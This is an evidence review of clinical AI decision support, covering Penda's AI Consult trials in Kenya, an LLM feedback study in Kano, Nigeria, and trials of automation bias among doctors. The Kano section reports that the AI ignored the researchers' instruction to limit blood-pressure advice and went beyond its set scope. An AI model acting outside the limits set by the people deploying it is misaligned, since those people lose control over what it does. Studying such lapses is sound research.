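Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. Penda's reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had caused harm, but the tool had failed to prevent some errors. In one case it did not suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A conventional drug alert can catch that kind of mistake if the pregnancy is in the record.

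Two of the reports concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. The tool was running in shadow mode, so the officer could not see the alerts. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool recommended oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always display properly, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if officers had seen and followed the advice.

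### Evidence that alerts can teach

Officers with AI Consult also began making fewer mistakes before the tool commented. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the first check in any category was red. Over the study, that share fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the shadow group.

The obvious explanation is that officers learned from the alerts. An officer warned several times about giving antibiotics for simple diarrhoea may stop prescribing them. Better histories could also have led to better diagnoses and treatments later in the same visit, but the histories also did better on their first check, before any alert in that visit could have helped. In a survey, officers described the tool as something that "sharpens my skills".

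But the first check depends on the notes, so officers may partly have learned what to write to avoid being flagged. Korom and colleagues did not run the stronger test of taking the tool away and seeing whether officers' decisions stayed better. The result is still encouraging for a tool that comments on clinicians' plans, because officers practise making the decision and then get feedback on it. An AI that wrote the plan first would give them less of that practice. Loss of skill is also possible, and researchers have looked for it in Polish colonoscopy centres.

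### The randomised trial: better notes, uncertain benefit for patients

Many of the same researchers then tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the results. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

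The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial did not show a benefit, because the interval includes 1, which means no difference.

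News coverage of the trial could therefore suggest that AI made outcomes better or worse. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

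Both sets of figures can be correct because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 8.6% of the control group. The Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If failures are more common at some clinics, the group with more patients there will look worse even if its officers do better than their colleagues in the same building. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

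| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, where failures are common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| B, where failures are rare | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend clinic A. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing the two groups within each clinic. In the Kenyan trial, the estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, although each clinic's estimate was very uncertain. The adjusted figure is the better guide, and it suggests about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

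The trial was too small to settle whether AI Consult reduces treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Two features of the trial may also have made the tool look less useful than it can be. The researchers added no incentives to use it, whereas Penda's earlier results had improved markedly once coaching began. The trial also started in the same network of clinics four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group had probably used a version of AI Consult before. If they had learned from its alerts, the gap between the groups would have been smaller.

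The gains in the notes were clearer. When the physicians rated 2,000 visits, officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But Agweyu and colleagues found no such gains when they counted specific decisions. Officers with and without AI were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to diagnose high blood pressure and to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed modest improvements, but the results still give some reason to doubt that better-rated plans always meant better care.

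The LLM cost about $0.04 per patient, not counting the cost of building and running the rest of the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits seen in the earlier study largely did not recur.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% mostly so, or about 92% in total. They considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the rest.

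Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and rejected it in 23.2%. Clinicians override older drug alerts about 80% of the time, so this response was much better, although following part of a suggestion is an easier standard to meet than accepting an alert. The physicians still judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified.

Outright rejections account for at most 232 of the 716 decisions the physicians found unjustified. In the other 484 or more, officers had followed the advice at least in part. Officers followed it fully in only 195 decisions, so even if the physicians had objected to all of those, they must also have found at least 289 of the 573 partial responses unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the most likely problem is that officers fixed one part of what the alert raised and left the rest.

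A mandatory pop-up can make an officer look at a problem without making them resolve it. Some officers may have had good reasons for leaving it unresolved that they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. In the earlier study, officers also complained that the tool sometimes overlooked reasons they had written down. One said it gave red alerts for injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

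Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that the recommendations are seldom wrong but help only about half the time. A yellow alert prompted Njeri to check the heart of a four-month-old with what looked like a cold. Njeri heard a murmur and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The review of red alerts would not have counted this success or any serious problem that the AI missed.

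### The officer plans first

AI Consult largely follows the advice of Amoei and colleagues that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The tool doesn't comment on a diagnosis until the officer has entered one. An alert about the history can still influence the diagnosis that follows, but the officer always has their own plan to compare with the AI's comment. They also still have that plan if the AI is wrong or the internet connection fails.

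Each comment is also fairly easy to check because it names a problem and gives a reason, so the officer can look at the relevant blood result or prescription. The AI can check only what the officer has recorded. In three of the 12 safety reports, the notes lacked the detail the AI would have needed or the patient left before care was complete.

The officers made every decision about diagnosis, prescribing and referral, and remained responsible for those decisions. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided the tool was outside its remit. This arrangement is reasonable while officers write the plans and have time to consider the AI's comments, but it does not settle who should be held responsible when the AI wrongly shows green and the officer relies on it.

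### Longer-term outcomes and rare harms

Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but too short to see whether better treatment of high blood pressure prevents strokes or whether a missed diagnosis of diabetes leads to complications. More careful plans might be expected to prevent some of these strokes and complications, but a trial would have to follow patients for years to detect the benefit.

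The trial also had little power to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. When no events are found, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of patients. With 4,693 patients, AI Consult could cause serious harm in up to about one visit in 1,600, or roughly 250 a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. This upper limit is not an estimate of the true rate, and it assumes that reviewers would have recognised any harm the AI caused.

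Only 1.5% of patients in the trial were over 55, so the trial provides little evidence about people like the 74-year-old with atrial fibrillation. Penda is also a private urban network with good records and regular audits. Clinics with weaker care might gain more from the tool, or they might lack the tests and medicines needed to act on its advice.

Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, suggested to Michigan Public that better AI could go beyond flagging errors and draft notes for health workers to edit, or deal with patients directly. OpenAI suggests an agent that takes actions in the health record once a clinician confirms them. These uses could save time, but the two Penda studies provide little evidence about their safety. The officers in those studies judged an AI's comments on plans they had written themselves, and never had to find mistakes in a plan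 written by the AI.

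## Nigerian clinics: care plans revised after AI feedback

Physicians rated Penda's care in Kenya from notes, without meeting the patients. The randomised trial there found better-rated plans but no clear gain in outcomes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool in Kano, Nigeria, and had a physician examine every patient before judging the plans.

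The study took place at two private clinics run by EHA Clinics. The plans came from community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma centred on outreach, maternal health and basic care. They usually work under a nurse or physician, but in understaffed public clinics they may be the main provider.

### Two plans for each patient

1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and advice. A prescription could depend on a test, such as a malaria drug to be given only if the malaria test was positive.
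2. An LLM read the note and commented on the whole plan. Its instructions asked for two or three short, high-priority points, listed the tests the clinics could run and warned against unnecessary ones.
3. The health worker revised the plan or left it alone, and the researchers kept both versions.
4. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment. Neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care.
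5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. They limited the urine test to women and girls aged seven or over and the anaemia test to adults.
6. The physician looked at the test results and rated the two versions, without being told which one followed the AI's comments.

The physicians also estimated how much healthy time a patient would lose by following the health worker's plan instead of the physician's. They made these estimates on a scale anchored by reference errors. For a child, an unnecessary antibiotic counted as five hours lost and untreated malaria as 11 weeks.

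The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025, with 21 health workers and eight physicians. Because of a software error, physicians at first always saw the original plan before the revised one, so the researchers discarded those ratings. That left 491 visits, 450 of them with complete ratings.

Each patient served as their own comparison, which removes the effect of differences between patients and between health workers. But no health workers revised their plans without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from taking a second look.

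### What the on-site physicians found

Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits they said the AI had helped them provide better care. They reported an AI error after only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because reporting one meant writing an explanation. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question said the feedback had contained errors.

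The physicians found an error in about 64% of the original plans. The error rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, with an uncertainty range from about four points lower to about two points higher. The physicians judged the two versions equally harmful in about half of cases, and in the rest they favoured the revised plan only slightly more often.

Omissions became slightly less common. The share of plans missing a medication fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Diagnoses did not improve, and the number of tests that physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The share of plans with the most severe expected harm fell by about one point. This result was borderline, so a real benefit for a few patients in danger remains possible.

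Bias against AI is unlikely to explain these ratings. Physicians who guessed which version was AI-assisted were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably when they believed AI had helped with it.

### What the academic reviewers found

Three academic physicians in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training, reviewed the records of 59 patients, and two of the three rated each case. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions. The table compares the academic and on-site physicians' ratings for these patients.

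| Effect of the AI's feedback | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | down 15.8 points | down 3.6 points |
| Plans risking short-term harm | down 12.5 points | down 5.0 points |
| Plans risking long-term harm | down 8.4 points | down 6.5 points |
| Judged the less harmful version | revised plan ahead by 25.4 points | original plan ahead by 7.1 points |

All four of the reviewers' results were statistically significant and none of the physicians' were, but this does not prove that the two groups differed on every measure. The physicians' estimates are imprecise because there were only 59 patients, and the two groups were close on long-term harm. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, which treats the two sets of ratings as independent, puts the gap between the groups at 12 points (±13) on errors and about 33 points (±27) on which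 version was less harmful. The disagreement over which plan to prefer is therefore better supported than the one over errors.

### Following the anaemia tests

Laboratory results can be used to check a plan without relying on anyone's opinion of it. This table shows the number of tests requested in each plan, for patients whom the researchers could classify as having or not having the condition. They counted patients with no relevant symptoms as not having it.

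| Condition | Patients | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 with it | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| | 560 without | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary infection | 15 with it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | 339 without | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia | 49 with it | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| | 400 without | 37 | 60 | 16 |

Health workers were testing far too many people for malaria in the dry season, and the AI's feedback cut some of the excess tests. For anaemia, the feedback led to 24 more tests and one more case found. Testing 24 people at random from the same group would have found two or three cases. The numbers are too small to show that the AI's selection of patients was worse than chance, but there is no evidence that it was good.

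Of the 49 patients with anaemia, 44 still had no test for it in their revised plan, a gap that a reviewer would not find by judging only whether advice to test a tired patient sounds careful. The extra tests may still have been worth doing, since testing is a small burden compared with the harm of a missed case, but they barely changed who would get treatment. Across the three conditions, the rate of wrong or missing treatment was 7.4% before the feedback and 0.4 percentage points lower after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

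The physicians did no better at finding anaemia. They ordered the test for only four of the 49 patients, so their judgement is an imperfect standard too. They were better at avoiding unnecessary tests.

In one malaria case, the plan got worse after the AI correctly advised the health worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was right, but the plan no longer included any way to confirm the diagnosis.

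### A woman with a painful leg

Abaluck and colleagues print the AI's feedback on one patient, a woman with a joint problem in her right leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The health worker planned to give naproxen, a painkiller of the same type as ibuprofen. The AI advised measuring her blood pressure again and, if it stayed high, starting or adjusting treatment for it before giving naproxen. It also suggested checking the joint for swelling, redness and stiffness, and monitoring her blood pressure closely if she needed naproxen.

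This is good general advice, because naproxen can raise blood pressure. But the researchers had instructed the AI to address high blood pressure only when there were signs of severe heart disease. Its feedback mentioned no such signs, so the AI went beyond the scope they had set.

The feedback also did little for the pain that had brought her in, because it cast doubt on the naproxen without including another painkiller. Close monitoring would be difficult too, since return visits were rare according to the instructions.

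The paper doesn't give the ratings for her plans, but patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure accounted for most of the disagreement between the reviewers and the physicians. A plan that treats a reading of 163/107 looks clearly better on paper than one that ignores it, but the physician who met the patient may have doubted that she would take daily tablets for a condition she couldn't feel, or thought treatment could wait.

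The reviewers could still be right. They had more training, and untreated high blood pressure can cause strokes years later. Nobody followed these patients long enough to find out, and the three laboratory tests are not relevant to blood pressure.

### Why the plans did not improve more

The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. The researchers used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to compare each suggestion with the physician's plan. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect.

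Health workers barely filtered this advice, following about 37% of the suggested changes that would have brought their care plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. For laboratory tests, they made more changes away from the physician's plan than toward it. The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, but a health worker who doesn't know which test a patient needs can't easily judge whether the AI's suggestion is right.

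Missing information explains part of the problem. The researchers took the health workers' plans, replaced the recorded symptoms and examination findings with the physicians', and ran the AI again. Its advice on tests improved. Suggestions that matched the physician's approach rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and suggestions that conflicted with it fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its advice on prescriptions hardly changed. With the better notes, the AI still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

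### Why the reviewers were more impressed

Reviewers may also give credit for fuller notes. All 18 health workers who answered the question said the AI had improved their record-keeping. A plan that covers more problems can also look more thorough, even if the additions don't help. The Nigerian study did not isolate this effect, but research on AI graders makes it plausible. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same clinical questions, and the longer answers scored higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of about 1.3 places in AI judges' rankings on one set of medical questions.

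Length itself may not raise scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to a given question scored higher, but when one group of AI writers produced answers more than twice as long as another's, the two groups' average scores were almost equal. Its proposed explanation is that graders with a fixed rubric reward the number of required points an answer covers. Such grading would still favour the revised plan for the woman with the painful leg if the rubric included "treats high blood pressure", whether or not the treatment would work for her.

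One result from Kano suggests that the ratings did not simply depend on whether the rater saw the patient or only read the records. GPT-5 also rated the plans for harm from the records alone, and like the on-site physicians it found only small, non-significant improvements across the larger sample. The academic reviewers had also seen the physician's own notes and the test results, so they were not relying on the health worker's account. Their preference may therefore owe less to reading records than to how they valued blood pressure treatment in 59 unusual cases.

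### How far the results apply

The AI was a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the registry entry *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). Current models are far more capable and would probably give better advice from the same notes, but they still couldn't use a symptom that the health worker never asked about or wrote down.

The study was also limited to two private clinics in one city, outside the malaria season. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) add in their slides that EHA's health workers are better trained than average and knew that nobody would carry out their plans. They may have revised the plans less carefully than if a patient's treatment had depended on them. Many of the cases were also outside their usual work, and in 77% of cases they said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician.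 Doctors might be better at judging which of the AI's advice to follow.

In the World Bank edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. This conclusion is fair for one round of comments from this model, but it is weak evidence about newer systems or tools that can prompt the health worker for missing details.

### Scoring plans from text alone

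Many evaluations of medical AI still score only what is written. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 written cases and revised them after seeing an AI's recommendations. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mostly because the revised plans had fewer omissions. An AI grader scored the plans against criteria drawn from a clinical reference work.

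That is a large gain, and better doctors and a newer AI may explain much of the difference from Kano. But a written case supplies the relevant facts, and its marking criteria specify in advance what the patient needs. The score can't show whether a clinician would have uncovered those facts, or whether a recommended treatment suits a patient who won't return. Simulated evaluations such as those of MIRA and AMIE have some of the same limits, because their designers decide what can be found.

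Text scores are still useful for comparing models cheaply and for catching contradictions, wrong doses and missed allergies, but they are not enough to justify letting an AI do more in a clinic. Before widening its scope, a clinic could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients and judge the plans blind, as in Kano, and run a few tests whether or not the plans include them. Random selection matters because the academic reviewers saw 59 cases chosen for being extreme, so their results can't be applied to ordinary patients.

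## Trials of doctors shown an AI's answer, right or wrong

The health workers in Kano adopted the AI's unhelpful suggestions almost as often as its helpful ones. Doctors have more training and might filter the advice better. Researchers can test this by giving doctors written cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and measuring how much the wrong advice worsens their performance.

### Two ways to rely on software too much

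Researchers divide automation bias into commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (missing a problem that the software didn't mention). If the AI's plan for the 74-year-old man sets the anticoagulant dose too high and leaves out a repeat kidney test, a doctor who trusts the plan and approves it unchanged makes both errors.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe a list of drugs for each of nine invented patients. Every list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, it did not warn about the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew they would get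 no alerts.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous prescription | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but with wrong alerts they did worse than with none. Without software, about half of them spotted the dangerous drug. When the software was running but failed to flag the drug, fewer than a quarter did, presumably because they took the lack of an alert to mean the drug was safe. Lyell and colleagues had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

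The students also followed most of the false alerts, whereas prescribers in hospitals and clinics override most drug alerts. Nine cases are probably too few to cause alert fatigue, and students have less experience to judge an alert by. Their results may therefore overstate how often practising doctors would follow a false alert.

### Does bias grow with the effort of checking?

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automated aids. They found automation bias even when people had a single task, although researchers in aviation and process control had generally thought it arose only when people juggled several. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and automated output that was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty verification complexity and suggest that people rely more on automation as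 checking it takes more mental effort.

If they are right, complete care plans are worrying because checking them takes so much work. But the evidence is thin. Only six of the 40 studies were in health care, the search ended in 2015, and few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

The prescribing experiment also tested the idea directly and did not support it. Some of the invented patients needed three drugs, while others needed eight and had more conditions and test results to consider. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous drug in 79.2% of the simpler cases and 75.0% of the more complex ones. Interrupting the students with a calculation made no significant difference either.

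One possible reason is that students could still easily check each drug on the longer lists by clicking through to the reference. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), found that students were about as likely to open the reference for the dangerous drug in a long list as in a short one. No single reference page would reveal a missing test or an outdated kidney result in a care plan.

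In the later analysis, when students opened the reference, they spent about 34% of their time reading it in cases without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Those who made errors had generally read less. But with wrong alerts, 46% missed the dangerous prescription despite opening the reference that described the problem.

Students spent less time checking each drug when a case involved more drugs. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds, with about 34% of that time spent on the reference. The median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds, with about 20% spent on the reference. That is roughly 55 seconds for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or 18 seconds per drug compared with 8. The calculation is rough because it combines medians with averages from a statistical model, but it suggests that people may check a long output for about as long as a short one.

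Researchers could test whether doctors show more automation bias with whole care plans by planting the same error in a single recommendation and in a ten-part plan, then comparing how often doctors catch it. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect more bias with whole plans, but nobody can say how much more.

### The Lahore trial: errors planted in half the cases

A medical student checking simple alerts is in a very different position from a trained physician reading an LLM's reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a 2025 trial, registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, that came closer to the physician's situation.

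The 44 participants were physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI.

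Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next diagnostic steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

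The raw gap in reasoning scores is 11.6 points. The adjusted gap of 14.0 points comes from a statistical model, and such models usually account for differences in vignette difficulty and physician skill. The adjustment widened the gap, which suggests that the group with flawed advice had a slight advantage by chance.

Both groups had GPT-4o, so the 14-point loss was due to errors in the advice. The trial can't show whether the physicians who received flawed advice would have done better with no AI.

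The average also understates the loss on the flawed cases. If the errors had no effect on the three sound vignettes, the loss on the other three must have been about 28 points. If the roughly 30% of physicians who never consulted the AI were also unaffected, the loss among those who did was closer to 40 points. These estimates could be too high, since physicians who noticed one error may have become suspicious of good advice in other cases.

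Real tools are wrong less often than this one was, so physicians in a typical clinic would lose fewer points overall. But seeing three faulty recommendations in an hour may also have made some physicians wary, which rare errors in a clinic would not do.

The Lahore trial tested diagnostic reasoning. The physicians didn't choose doses, arrange referrals or plan follow-up, so applying the result to whole care plans is an inference. The inference is plausible, because a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis will probably accept the treatment that goes with it. But doctors may be better at spotting a wrong dose of a drug they prescribe every week than a wrong explanation for an unusual set of symptoms.

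### What good advice is worth

A fair assessment also has to count what doctors gain when the AI is right. An early study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant improvement in physicians' scores when they could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. One proposed explanation was that the physicians had little practice prompting an LLM.

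A second Stanford-led trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), is more relevant to care plans because it tested decisions about what to do for a patient. In the trial, 92 physicians worked through up to five cases based on real patients, with new information arriving in stages. All could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Such decisions often have no single right answer. For instance, a suspicious lump in the lung might call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans in one with a short life expectancy.

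Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also took about two minutes longer per case. The gain was still 5.4 points after adjustment for the extra time, but it fell to 3.7 points after adjustment for the length of the answers. Some of the improvement seems to have come from writing more, as may also have happened in Kenya and Kano.

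The scoring rewarded good decisions but did not penalise bad ones, so physicians would not have lost points if the AI had encouraged them to add a harmful treatment. A separate assessment of harm was fairly reassuring. GPT-4 made the plans more complete, and reviewers rated 7.7% of the answers written with it as potentially causing severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

A third trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), changed how physicians and the AI work together. Seventy US physicians used a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The score without AI was 75%,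 but it comes from the second group's initial answers, so part of that group's improvement may be due to taking another look.

These gains can be compared with the loss in Lahore because both trials scored diagnostic reasoning in similar ways. Everett and colleagues found gains of 6.8 and 9.9 points after adjustment, while the estimated loss on a flawed case in Lahore was 28 points. On those figures, the advice would have to be seriously wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases to cancel out the gains. This is only a rough guide because the trials used different physicians and vignettes, but it suggests that doctors can benefit on average from an AI that sometimes misleads them.

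Doctors' average scores can improve with AI even when some doctors make serious new mistakes. When physicians revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Improvements in other cases don't help a patient whose doctor abandoned a correct answer.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla reach a more radical conclusion from this research. In a 2026 *JAMA* article, reported by Medical Economics, they argue that where AI consistently outperforms humans, having doctors correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they draw on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human helped only when the human outperformed the model.

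The 2024 diagnostic trial fits that argument, since GPT-4 alone did much better than physicians using it. The two later trials fit it less well. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone on management decisions (43.0% and 43.7%), and Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between AI alone and either way of working together. In all three trials, the AI received a written case in which someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which findings to include. A doctor in a clinic has to supply that information, and in the Kano study the AI's advice on tests improved when a physician had supplied it.

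### Training, citations and confidence ratings

The Lahore result is discouraging for hopes that a short course will prevent automation bias. The course covered the critical evaluation of AI output, and at 20 hours it was more training than most clinicians are likely to get. Training may still reduce the bias, but we can't tell from this trial because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

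Clinical experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which medical students deferred to such advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

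Another approach is to show doctors why the AI reached its answer, but explanations may simply make the answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of its reasoning didn't eliminate the effect.

Citations ought to be better, because a doctor can read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported that answer, then gave a final answer.

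Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Much depended on whether they thought at least one citation supported the AI:

| Situation | Citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

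The physicians were sensible to trust the AI more when its citations seemed to support its answer, because it was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others. But the same apparent support led them to give up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been the more plausible ones anyway. Still, the physicians had to judge every source before moving on, which is more checking than doctors in a busy clinic are likely to manage.

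A traffic-light rating of the AI's advice would be quicker to read than a list of sources, but its value would depend on how often it was wrong. A red or yellow rating on a flawed recommendation would show the doctor where to spend time, while a green one could have the same effect as a misleading citation. Physicians at Penda found errors in a third of the treatments that AI Consult had left green, which suggests that such mistakes may be common. A clinic considering confidence ratings should therefore ask how doctors perform when the rating is wrong, because their average score could rise solely because they trust good advice more.

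A single colour rating for a plan with ten decisions would not show which one was faulty. Rating each decision separately would direct attention only to what the AI had written. Neither approach would flag a missing kidney test unless the system also checked for omissions, which AI judges do poorly.

Doctors' confidence is not a dependable safeguard either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and less burdened with the AI, even when it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

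### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

Doctors who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's should have something to compare it with. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to one of two workflows that differed in this order. In one, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before writing their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote an assessment using conventional resources, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

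Overall scores did not differ significantly. The AI-first group was 3.0 points ahead, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 7.6 ahead, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for patients, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). It took 631 seconds per case compared with 688, though this difference could be due to chance.

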